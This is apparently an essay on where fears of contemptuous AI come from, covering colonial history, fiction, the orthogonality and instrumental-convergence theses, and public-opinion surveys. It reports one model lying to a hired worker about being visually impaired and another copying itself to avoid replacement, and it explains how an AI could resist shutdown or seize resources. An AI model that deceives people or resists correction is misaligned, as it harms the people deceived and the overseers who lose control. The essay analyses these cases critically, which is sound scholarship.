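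Cave starts with Aristotle, who argued that reason separates people born to rule from those born to be ruled, and that anyone who lacks it is a slave by nature. Cave says this view was far from dominant for most of the next two thousand years, because Christians valued piety above cleverness and kings claimed to rule by divine or inherited right. It came back in the seventeenth century, when Europeans wanted a justification for colonial expansion. In the nineteenth century, the cleric Frederic Farrar wrote that "primitive peoples" had not added "one iota" to the world's knowledge, arts or manufactures, and such arguments were used to excuse the destruction of these peoples.

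Scientists then tried to measure the difference, first with skulls and, after that failed, with mental tests. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", believed that the poor were poor because they had inherited less ability. During the First World War, American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham, one of the psychologists, used the results to rank what he called race groups, and his work contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences had no basis.

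Fictional machines usually don't state the premise that ability determines how much someone matters, and readers who grew up with that idea don't need them to. The people in Cave's history stated it in print, holding that the more intelligent were entitled to govern the less intelligent and take their land.

Several of the stories support Cave's explanation more directly than he mentions. Samuel Butler was a settler in a British colony when he imagined machines ruling people, and the machines in "Neanderthal Planet" keep the last humans on a reserve. Cave does point to H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), which has Martians in place of machines. Its narrator asks readers to remember what European settlers did to the Tasmanians before judging the Martians too harshly.

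Cave's history also explains condescension, which slavery alone does not. Rudyard Kipling described colonized people as "half-devil and half-child" and thought that ruling them was a burden and a duty. The humanoids likewise see Underhill as a child they have a duty to rule, but they don't think he is wicked.

This explanation of why people today fear AI is a hypothesis, though. Cave acknowledges that he is assuming the old associations still influence beliefs, and he cites research showing that students and teachers connect race with intelligence. He doesn't show that people who make such connections are more afraid of machines. He quotes the researcher Kate Crawford's remark that the loudest voices warning of superintelligence belong to affluent white men, and suggests that they have the most to lose if something cleverer arrives, while people already oppressed by supposed superiors might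 worry less. That is plausible, but affluent white men had the loudest voices on most subjects in the technology industry, whether or not those subjects frightened them. A survey that measured both fear of AI and belief in a ranking by intelligence would be a better test.

The psychologist Steven Pinker writes that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and that history's despots are products of natural selection in one species of primate. He and Cave agree that people associate intelligence with domination and could stop doing so, but they disagree about where the association came from. Pinker also concludes that intelligent systems needn't want to dominate anyone, a claim that a history of how people came to fear them can't establish.

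### Companies and technicians

Some of the most destructive machines have no opinion of people. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discusses one in his BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. In the example, which comes from Elon Musk, somebody gives an AI the harmless task of picking strawberries. The AI keeps redesigning itself to do the job better, until it would cover the whole Earth with strawberry fields, regardless of who lived there.

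Chiang argues that the technology companies whose leaders are giving the warnings are the ones that really behave like this. They pursue growth and market share with little thought for what they destroy on the way. He thinks Silicon Valley's capitalists can't imagine capitalism ending, so they imagine the world ending through capitalism disguised as a computer. Salon (2017) quotes him as saying that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". In a passage that Boucher reprints on his website, Chiang says he wants machines to wake up, by which he means that companies should recognize the consequences of what they do.

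Chiang's comparison with companies explains indifference well. Neither the strawberry machine nor the machine that paved over a town is hostile to people, just as a company that pollutes a river is usually not hostile to the fish. The comparison explains AM and Bisson's travellers less well. Chiang was also writing mainly about what businessmen say in interviews. To apply his idea to fiction, a critic would have to show that authors had companies in mind too, which is easy for *R.U.R.*, named after a company, and much harder for the Berserkers, which come from an army. The comparison is also imperfect because employees can object and governments can fine companies, so even a greedy company is less single-minded than the strawberry machine.

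In Walter Tevis's novel *Mockingbird* (1980), a man sees contempt in a robot's face and attributes it to the people who built the robot. The novel is set in a future where robots run what is left of society and hardly anybody can read. The man was brought up to fear and respect robots, and has never looked closely at one before. In the passage that Biblioklept's *They had given robots to the world* reprints, he decides that the robot means nothing. He finds its face stupid and empty, and identical to thousands of others, but beneath the emptiness he senses "contempt for the ordinary life of men and women", which the technicians who made the robot had felt. They had promised that robots would spare people drudgery and leave them free to grow inwardly, which he considers a lie. He concludes that somebody must have hated human life to make such a thing.

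The robot in this scene doesn't despise anyone. It resembles a park bench with an armrest in the middle to stop homeless people from lying down. The attitude toward homeless people is that of whoever ordered the bench, and a person trying to sleep there can tell. If Tevis's character is right, it is pointless to ask what the robot thinks of people or to try to change its mind, because the only people worth arguing with were its designers, who finished their work long ago.

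He may be wrong about the designers, because a few lines earlier he says people invented robots out of a blind love for the technology. Technicians who loved their work that much might never have considered what it would do to everyone else, which would make them indifferent, like Chiang's companies. The robot would look the same in either case. They took little more care over their machines' feelings. Spofforth, the most advanced robot in the novel, longs to die, but they built him so that he can't kill himself.

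The robots in *R.U.R.* learn their makers' contempt and repeat it. Tevis's robot doesn't need to learn it, because a machine can act on its maker's low opinion of people without sharing it.

### Scary stories about language models

*Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, a 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, extends this kind of explanation to language models. It argues that stories about AI developing a will to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people reveal more about the people telling them than about the models. The essay is about desire and survival and barely mentions contempt, but it asks the same question as Chiang and quotes him.

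The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, when it couldn't solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots, hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being visually impaired. The essay checks this popular anecdote against the transcripts, which show that researchers had told the model to hire someone, provided the account, given it a false name and reminded it what it was doing when it lost track. The model did come up with the lie itself, and the essay attributes this to the many online accounts of how hard such puzzles are for people with poor sight.

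The other anecdote comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and one of the founders of modern AI. He told a London audience in July 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced, and that it really didn't want researchers to shut it down. The essay traces the story to an experiment in which researchers had told the model to pursue a goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then gave the model an email that said the company planned to replace it with one that wouldn't pursue that goal, and that explained how it might copy itself.

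These corrections are useful because they restore details that make both stories less alarming, but they don't establish everything the essay claims. Researchers set up both situations, but a model might still get into a similar one without them, and both cases involve models from 2025 or earlier. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, tells the author that people have modelled their AI fantasies on big corporations. She also warns that a system with access to somebody's bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was only playing a role.

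The essay also relies on a theory of what it takes to want something. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo tells the author that a machine would care about its survival only if it had something like a living body, whose parts depend on one another and could fail at any moment. A chatbot's words don't affect whether it continues to exist, so on this view it has nothing at stake. It would probably also lack contempt, at least the proud kind, since a machine that doesn't care what happens to it is unlikely to care how it ranks. But this is one school of thought about minds, and a model, like the strawberry machine, could still treat people badly without caring about anything in Di Paolo's sense.

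### Where a fear comes from and whether it is justified

Even if all these critics are right that people fear intelligent machines because of slavery, colonialism and the behaviour of large companies, it doesn't follow that the machines are safe. The source of the fear isn't evidence about the machines, and finding out whether they are dangerous requires studying them directly. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a belief only because of where it came from.

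The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang's BuzzFeed essay shortly after it appeared, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agrees that the imagined machines resemble modern capitalism, and sees the resemblance as an example of a more general pattern. Evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability, each while ignoring most of what people value. If he is right, Chiang's comparison may make the fear of such machines more reasonable. Companies are made up of people, most of whom have consciences, and still do a lot of harm in pursuit of a single number. There is no obvious reason to expect less harm from a computer that pursues one without people involved.

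Hinton also had an argument that doesn't depend on his anecdote. When the Quanta Magazine essayist asked whether the model had a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will realize that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Mitchell replied that people don't behave like that, since someone sent to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't try to accumulate all the world's resources first. They disagree about how intelligent agents work, and showing where either of them got the idea wouldn't settle that.

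Cave says that the history of intelligence testing doesn't discredit the whole science. He traces the worry about professional jobs to the prestige of intelligence, but allows that the worry may be partly legitimate.

The origin of a fear matters when the fear has no other support. Someone who expects machines to despise people only because machines in stories usually do has no reason left once the stories have another explanation. The number of stories doesn't strengthen the case. Cave and Dihal's 300 works came from writers who had lived with much the same history, had often read one another, and had never observed the machines they described, so the works are far from 300 independent pieces of evidence.

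## Whether a more capable mind would look down on us

Even if stories about machines that despise people are poor evidence, some of them might contain a good argument. To judge that argument fairly, a reader has to stop treating the stories as real events.

### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, found that when he raised the subject, the first reply was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. His 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* argues that reasoning from such stories is a mistake, even for people who know they are invented. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, but the story still comes readily to mind. If he asks people to suppose that somebody builds a very intelligent machine, they may object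 that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though it had happened on another planet.

Yudkowsky once made the mistake himself. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people more intelligent, someone cited an unimpressive character from a Vernor Vinge novel. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then remembered that the character was fictional.

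Stories also mislead by being specific. An author can't write that the hero carried a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent, so every story follows a single detailed path, however uncertain its author is about the future. Someone who begins by asking whether machines will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one path from an enormous number without any reason. Yudkowsky suggests that it would take 98 bits of evidence just to make that possibility worth considering. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so 98 bits would pick out one from about 3 × 10²⁹. He didn't calculate the figure, but it illustrates how much evidence people skip when they start from a film's scenario.

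His warning applies to kind machines too, so nobody can cite Iain M. Banks's Minds to show that superintelligent machines will be good company. It also applies to the example that writers on AI risk use most, an invented machine that turns the world into paperclips. That example is worth discussing only if the reasoning behind it is sound, and novelists' examples should be judged the same way.

### The argument many stories imply

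Few fictional machines spell out the whole of their reasoning, but many stories imply something like this:

1. The machine is more capable than people.
2. It notices this.
3. Whatever is less capable matters less.
4. The machine therefore disregards people.

The first step is a fair assumption, though the result of any comparison depends on which abilities are compared, and QT-1 chose ones that suited him. The second is also plausible, because a machine that works with or against people needs a fairly accurate idea of what they can do. But noticing a difference in ability doesn't require having an opinion about it. A hospital nurse knows that most of her patients can't walk as far as she can, and she uses this to decide where to put the chairs.

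A nurse can't learn how much her patients matter by measuring their speed and stamina. She will probably conclude from those measurements that the weakest need most of her attention. She would conclude that they deserve less of it only if she already believed that ability determines importance.

Greater intelligence would let a machine measure the gap between its abilities and ours more precisely, but to look down on us, it would also have to believe that lesser ability makes us worth less. A story can give a machine superior ability without giving it that value.

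Even with the third step, the conclusion is too strong. Most drivers think a dog matters less than a child, and they still brake for the dog. A machine would disregard people only if it gave their interests so little weight that they no longer outweighed the inconvenience of respecting them. It would also have to act on its opinion that people matter less, which it might not do if it doesn't care what matters overall.

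### Intelligence and final goals

The best-known argument for separating what a machine can do from what it values is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom bases the thesis on the point that an agent can search for the best plan to achieve any goal. His examples are AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi forever, or to make paperclips.

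He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs never move anybody to act without some desire. Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right, because it would be enough if a strong desire could override whatever motives a belief produced. He also doesn't need every goal to be reasonable. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, but Bostrom leaves that question open, since such a man could still be brilliant at planning.

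Bostrom's paper suggests that even aliens, if they evolved as a social species, might worry about their reputation or resent those who don't do their share, but that an artificial mind need not care about either. Contempt also depends on caring about rank, so an artificial mind need not feel it. Clever people who sneer are little evidence of how clever machines would behave, because human minds are all very similar compared with the range of possible minds. Bostrom's example is the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different but whose brains would be hard to tell apart.

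He also quotes Yudkowsky on the covers of old science fiction magazines, where a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably found her attractive and didn't consider whether the alien would. An author who makes a machine despise human weakness may have made a similar mistake. Whether people are contemptible depends partly on the observer's standards, so even a very perceptive observer wouldn't necessarily despise them.

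Under the orthogonality thesis, any goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine could value rank above everything else and treat people with contempt. The thesis undermines both the claim that an intelligent machine must look down on people and the claim that it must be kind to them, but it doesn't establish how likely either outcome is. Cooper (2022) complains in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* that people who worry about AI often slide between three positions. The most modest is that intelligence doesn't guarantee good motives. A bolder one is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, and the boldest is that intelligence and motives will be almost unrelated in practice. Bostrom's examples support the most modest position, but the other two depend on how people build machines.

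### Harm without a low opinion

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, explains how a machine could disregard people without taking the third step. Some things are useful for almost any final goal. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi has a reason to keep running and to acquire more computers, because both let it calculate more of them.

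Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings might be threats to a more capable machine, and that "they certainly constitute physical resources". Even a machine with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't conflict with its goals.

A machine can resist being switched off without having feelings about its survival. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had earlier called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that filing a tax return serves many goals, yet nobody would normally say that people have a drive to do it.

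The reasons also vary with the machine's circumstances. If people are useful to the pi machine, it has a reason to treat them well as long as it expects to get more decimals by doing so. Samuel Butler hoped this kind of usefulness would protect people, but worried that the protection would end once machines could reproduce without human help. Bostrom worries about the same moment, but he also accepts that seizing resources may not be worth the effort if a machine lacks the technology to do it easily or faces rivals of similar power.

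Yudkowsky (2008) stated the idea most famously in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". It may have another use for the atoms in a person's body. The journalist Tom Chivers took the title of a book from this line, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in a *Book Review* on his blog. In a later version, quoted in a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip machine that leaves someone alive gives up the paperclips it could have made from that person. Caplan, who doubts much of the case for AI risk, agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice".

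Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) again describes machines that kill people without hating them. Its title makes a much stronger claim than the sentence from 2008. The two theses imply that a powerful enough AI could destroy people without hating them. The prediction that it would do so also depends on its makers failing to give it enough concern for people and on nobody being able to stop it.

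In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the think tank Sapience Project, Eden (2016) finds that nearly all careful accounts of superintelligence reject the robot uprising of the films and attribute the danger to indifference. Eden also describes critics who attack film plots believing they are refuting researchers. Showing that computers have no reason to hate anyone answers *The Terminator*, but it doesn't refute Bostrom, whose argument doesn't depend on machines hating people.

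### The same choice from different attitudes

A small calculation shows how hard it can be to tell these attitudes apart. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and a real system may not work like this. Suppose a machine gives every plan a score of G + wH, where G is how far the plan advances the machine's own goal, H is how much it improves human welfare, and w is the weight the machine gives to that welfare. It has three plans to choose from:

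- Plan A has G = 100 and H = 10.
- Plan B has G = 101 and H = 0.
- Plan C has G = 90 and H = −10, so it harms people and also sets back the machine's own goal.

| Attitude | w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1 | 110 | 101 | 80 | A |
| Contempt, as a heavy discount | 0.05 | 100.5 | 101 | 89.5 | B |
| Indifference | 0 | 100 | 101 | 90 | B |
| Malice | −2 | 80 | 101 | 110 | C |

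The contemptuous machine and the indifferent one both choose plan B. Plan A beats B only if 100 + 10w is greater than 101, so w, the weight the machine gives people's interests, must be more than 0.1. Someone who saw only the choice could not tell whether the machine had discounted people's interests or never considered them.

A mildly malicious machine can make the same choice. Plan C beats B only when w is below −1.1, so a machine with w = −0.5 also chooses B. It would like people to suffer, but unlike AM in Harlan Ellison's story, not enough to give up 11 points of its own goal.

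An observer could learn more by testing a larger benefit to people. If plan A improved human welfare by 30 instead of 10, the contemptuous machine would score it at 101.5 and choose it, while the indifferent machine would still choose B. But contempt can also reduce the weight on human welfare to zero, and then no set of plans will distinguish it from indifference. The observer would then have to improve the machine's opinion of people and see whether the weight rose, or understand the machine's reasons.

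In this example people lose all the benefit of plan A for one extra point of G. This doesn't show that the machine had anything against them, or even that it gained much. The example can also be reassuring, because a machine that gave human welfare just over a tenth of the weight it gave its own goal would have chosen plan A. But the weight needed depends on how much G the machine gives up by choosing A. If plan A had only 51 points of G, w would have to be more than 5, and a machine that cared equally about people and its goal would still choose B.

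The formula doesn't account for condescension because it doesn't specify who decides what counts as welfare. Williamson's humanoids would give human welfare a very high weight (w). The problem is their measure of welfare (H), which includes Underhill's safety but not his wish to drive his own car.

### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

If a very intelligent machine could work out how much people matter, w could not take just any value. Bostrom allowed in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. The philosopher Steve Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), a chapter of the 2017 collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*, tries to show how this might happen, mostly from premises that Bostrom accepts.

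Petersen begins with the difficulty of specifying a machine's goal. Even "maximize paperclips" is vague. A programmer would have to specify whether staples count, whether a paperclip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether it still counts if there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. If paperclips have to be useful, the machine becomes much less threatening. Nobody could write down all the answers in advance, so a machine with a complex goal must learn what the goal is.

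Petersen appeals to coherence to explain how a machine could learn a final goal. The difficulty is that a learner needs a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, and any standard the machine used to correct its goal would seem to be its real goal. People often start with a vague aim, such as being happy, and make it more definite by fitting it with their other aims and what they know about the world. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, he seems to have improved his goals, not merely replaced them.

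Coherence alone doesn't make anyone good. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. Petersen therefore adds a step about personal identity: a lasting plan has to fit the goals of one's future self. Parfit's man fails at this because he books painful operations for Tuesdays and, when Tuesday comes, would want to cancel. Because a program can copy, split and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between its future self and a descendant that carries on its goals.

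Petersen then runs the same reasoning backwards. The machine will see that it is carrying on its makers' goals, and that these are entangled with other people's. To make sense of its own purpose, it will have to look for a coherent way to satisfy everyone's goals. He thinks this is close to what ethical reasoning is.

The backward step is the weakest. Many people know exactly what their parents hoped they would become and do something else, without being obviously incoherent. A machine could likewise understand why its designers wanted paperclips without letting that guide what it does. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and he concedes that his argument doesn't cover a goal simple enough to program exactly, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely described paperclip.

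If he is right, people would not have to impress the machine to be safe. It would take their goals seriously because its own goals came from them, even if it still thought they were slow.

### Two meanings of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, which appeared in *Ratio* in 2022, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two different senses. They reconstruct the case from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both, but think a machine would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater, to escape human control, while the second premise, the orthogonality thesis, concerns instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given end.

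They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may realize that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

A chess program that can't think beyond the board isn't much of a danger to anyone. To be dangerous, it would have to realize that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved Go program and list thoughts it is supposed to have, including that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They then list thoughts it supposedly never has, such as that stabbing someone hurts and should be avoided, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They see no good reason why the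 program would have the first set of thoughts but not the second.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program can have all of these thoughts. It can understand that stabbing people hurts them. But when it considers whether to change its goal, the only standard it can judge by is winning at Go. Changing the goal would usually mean winning less often, so it keeps the goal. Greater intelligence also makes a mind more likely to reject some propositions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because they are false. If "better" means better for winning at Go, then the program is correct to reject the idea that some things are more important than winning.

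Müller and Cannon fairly object that people do reflect on their goals and change them. Häggström suggests that this shows how unclear people are about what they want, rather than how intelligent they are. His best example of a person who sticks to one goal is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother. He admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what is in dispute.

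The assumption would fail if there were an objectively correct morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn it, and learning it compelled the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and Häggström doubts that they all hold, though he gives the possibility some probability.

The stories imply that a machine will see through human pretensions and conclude that people don't matter. Someone who accepts this argument also assumes that there is a truth about how much people matter, that importance depends on ability, that intelligence reveals this, and that the machine will act on it. A reader who doubts that intelligence would make a machine good has nearly all the same reasons to doubt that it would make one contemptuous.

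A machine that discovered the true morality might still be bad for people. Häggström recalls Bostrom's case in which the right thing to do is to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce very little for their weight, so a perfectly moral machine would replace them with something more efficient. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would convert almost all of the accessible universe to producing pleasure but leave the Milky Way to people. The machine wouldn't despise the people it replaced. It would count their pleasure at full value, but it could produce more pleasure from the same matter.

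Müller and Cannon acknowledge that they may be wrong, and that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage.

### What a machine might inherit

Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with humanlike values and dispositions. The language models built since then make this look doubtful. Developers trained them on an enormous amount of human writing, then trained them further to behave as the developers wanted, without ever giving them a short, exact final goal.

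The orthogonality thesis describes which minds are possible, but developers don't choose among them at random. A mind formed from human writing will probably be closer to a human mind than to one whose goal is to count grains of sand. Bostrom foresaw a similar case, in which a machine copied from a particular human brain might inherit that person's motives, though he warned that the copying or later improvements could easily corrupt them.

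This weakens one of the usual objections to contemptuous machines. Eden reports that researchers reject the idea of human traits somehow popping into existence in a computer, and they are right to reject it for a computer that nobody has given any. But a language model's training text is full of people ranking one another. It includes Aristotle on natural slaves, the case for intelligence tests, a great deal of office gossip and the speeches of fictional robots. If a model picked up the belief that less capable beings matter less, it would have learned the third step from people, much as Radius did in *R.U.R.*

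A model could also learn the opposite from people. The same text includes the Sermon on the Mount, the case against slavery and parents' accounts of caring for their babies, and further training may strengthen some of this and suppress the rest. So we can't tell what models will think of people just from knowing that they learn from them. Writing convincing speeches for AM didn't mean that Harlan Ellison gave human welfare little weight in his own decisions, and it wouldn't necessarily mean that of a model.

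If superior ability were enough to produce contempt for humans, machines should grow more contemptuous as they became more capable, whatever text they were trained on. If the contempt comes from the training text instead, changing the text should change the contempt, and researchers can test this.

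## What surveys, interviews and public debate show

People, like language models, pick up ideas about AI from what others have written and filmed. Most researchers who have surveyed or interviewed the public about AI have asked whether people fear it or approve of it, but hardly any have asked what people think an AI would want or how it would regard humans.

### The imagination gap

The most recent study, *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), reports on interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. Thirty took part between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and thirty between October 2024 and February 2025. None studied science or engineering or worked in IT. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future involving robots and AI, and a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked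 what the student actually expected.

The students found it easy to imagine a bad future. One described everything in flames, a civil war between humans and robots, and perhaps a robot dictatorship, then added that this was probably from some film whose title he didn't know. Roughly a third of the students at some point just named a well-known work (one answered simply, "Like the Matrix!") and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest.

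The students found a good future harder to describe. One said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country safer, and others described robots that washed the dishes or a house that obeyed spoken commands. They imagined society being overturned in the bad futures but staying much the same, with better appliances, in the good ones.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". They argue that science fiction gives people many story templates for a terrible future with AI and very few for a good one. Across the 60 interviews, they found only a few references to positive science fiction, from *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. Some students borrowed the pleasant opening of a film, before anything went wrong.

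The gap is clear in the interviews, but its cause is less certain. People may find trouble easier to describe than contentment, whatever the subject. Someone asked to imagine a terrible marriage and a wonderful one might have more to say about the terrible one. The students didn't do the same exercise for a subject that science fiction has neglected, so their answers have no baseline. One student said that negative futures appear in more stories because a world where everyone is happy offers less drama. That may also be why people find such a world hard to describe.

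Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, yet 50 mentioned it without being asked, including at least 35 who had not said they liked it. One said *Terminator* had influenced him even though he had never seen it. Another knew about machine takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet. Eight students said science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them still referred to it.

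These references show that the stories are familiar, but not that anyone believes them, because people can use a story as a figure of speech without thinking it is true.

The bad futures the students described included uprisings, machine dictatorships and people who were no longer needed. Like the categories in the counts of fiction, these don't specify the machines' motives, and the published account of the interviews doesn't mention any question about motives.

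One student's answer came close to describing condescension. The student worried that robots would do everything for people, who would then sit at home all day feeling useless, "like in WALL-E". In that film, machines on a spaceship look after the passengers so thoroughly that the passengers hardly walk any more. Jack Williamson's humanoids impose much the same life on Underhill, also without hating him.

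### What the students expected

Few students treated the films as forecasts. Six called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic, while most of the others thought it exaggerated something true. One said she thought first of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection didn't think it would happen like that. Students who thought the darkest futures partly possible usually put them 100 to 200 years away.

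A few students had found the films' portrayals so negative that they reacted against them and came to think better of AI. Vicsek and Pinter also see a danger in this scepticism, because people may dismiss a real problem when it sounds like the plot of a film.

The students in the second group relied less on science fiction. In 2021 and 2022, several students had said that their only experience was with assistants such as Siri, which they didn't consider real AI. In 2024 and 2025, many had used ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney or something similar, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some of them found the films more believable now that a program could converse so fluently, while others thought that using one had shown that the films exaggerated.

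These were different students, so the comparison doesn't show anyone changing their mind, and news coverage had also changed. But the shift fits another finding. *Does “distance lend enchantment”?* reports that ChatGPT was the example of AI that stood out most when Americans discussed deepfakes in three focus groups. Older impressions can persist too. *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports that one participant in a consultation about medical AI recalled first learning of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films, which made it seem like a fantasy.

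Experience with a chatbot is better evidence of what such programs can do than a film is, but it is weaker evidence of their motives. A chatbot may be polite because its developers trained it to be, and its manners don't show a user what it would do with more power. The Budapest interviews also ended in February 2025, and the systems people use have since become much more capable.

### What earlier surveys measured

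In 2019 Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and their colleague Coughlan published *"Scary Robots"*, a survey of a nationally representative sample of the British public. They asked whether people had heard of each of the four hopes and four fears from Cave and Dihal's study of fiction, and how each made them feel. According to *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024), the item about an uprising was that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us". Someone who found this frightening could have been picturing a machine that hated people, one that ignored them, or one that a government had misused, and the question didn't distinguish between these.

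Bode and colleagues adapted four of the eight items for a survey about AI weapons. The polling company YouGov surveyed just over 500 adults in each of France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. The new item about an uprising mentions a motive, since it describes a "malevolent super-intelligence" that overthrows its creators. But respondents only said whether they knew stories of this kind and which of the four kinds had most influenced their thinking, so their answers don't show whether they expect real machines to be malevolent.

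In all four countries, the most influential stories were about smarter weapons that can both attack people and protect them. Stories about uprisings came second except in Japan, where 34 per cent of respondents said none of the four kinds of story had influenced them.

When they could answer in their own words, many respondents wrote about malice by people rather than by machines. A French respondent thought it almost certain that somebody hungry for power would misuse AI, as with any technology. Bode and colleagues suggest that the *Terminator* image may be less influential than many people assume. The answer closest to contempt came from a respondent in Japan, who wrote that as AI evolves, "we will understand the stupidity of human beings", though at least in the English translation, "we" means people rather than machines.

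An American survey from the spring of 2020 offers some indirect evidence about motives. In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked 1,222 people to choose as many items as they liked from a list of things AI might be able to do. Replacing human jobs was one of the two most popular choices, picked by 624 people, and 532 chose surveillance. Only 228 thought AI could take over the world, and 87 thought it could feel emotion.

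The last two figures overlap by at most 87 people, so at least 141 of the 228 thought AI could take over the world but didn't credit it with emotion. Unless they skipped that option carelessly, they were not picturing a machine with AM's rage. They may have pictured one that was indifferent to people, or one that had a low opinion of them without feeling anything. The question was also about what AI can do, and someone may believe that a machine could take over the world but not that it would want to.

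In March 2020, for *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) asked a representative sample of 1,936 Americans to say in their own words what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half gave a general answer about technology, such as "robots" or "computers". Another 13 per cent mentioned a danger, 11 per cent mentioned science fiction, and 9 per cent mentioned a benefit. Only 56 people, or about 3 per cent, thought first of AI taking over or ending the world. To measure approval, the researchers then asked whether people supported developing AI, funding research on it or banning it.

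None of these surveys can show how many people expect machines to despise them. It would help to ask one question, "If an AI harmed a lot of people, what would be the most likely reason?" The answers could include that it hated them, thought they were inferior, didn't care about them, was trying to protect them, or was following someone's orders. Researchers could then compare the answers of people who knew different stories.

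### Films and novels

When people name a story about AI, they nearly always name a film or television series. Brewer and colleagues' respondents most often named *Terminator* (35 people), *I, Robot* (15), *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (12), *2001: A Space Odyssey* (10) and *Star Trek* (5). Some who named *I, Robot* may have meant Isaac Asimov's book, but the researchers counted them together with people who mentioned Will Smith, the film's star.

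The pattern extends beyond Hollywood. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents to the survey on AI weapons named works of popular culture, mostly Indian films such as *Robot*, *2.0* and *Ra.One*. Japanese respondents mentioned anime, and a few mentioned books. The Hungarian students named no Hungarian science fiction, and most could name only one or two titles of any kind.

Researchers have added to the imbalance. Nader and colleagues asked for opinions on 15 titles and series, all films, television programmes or video games. Brewer and colleagues asked how often people watched science fiction but not how often they read it, so a keen reader who rarely watched it would have seemed to have no interest in the genre.

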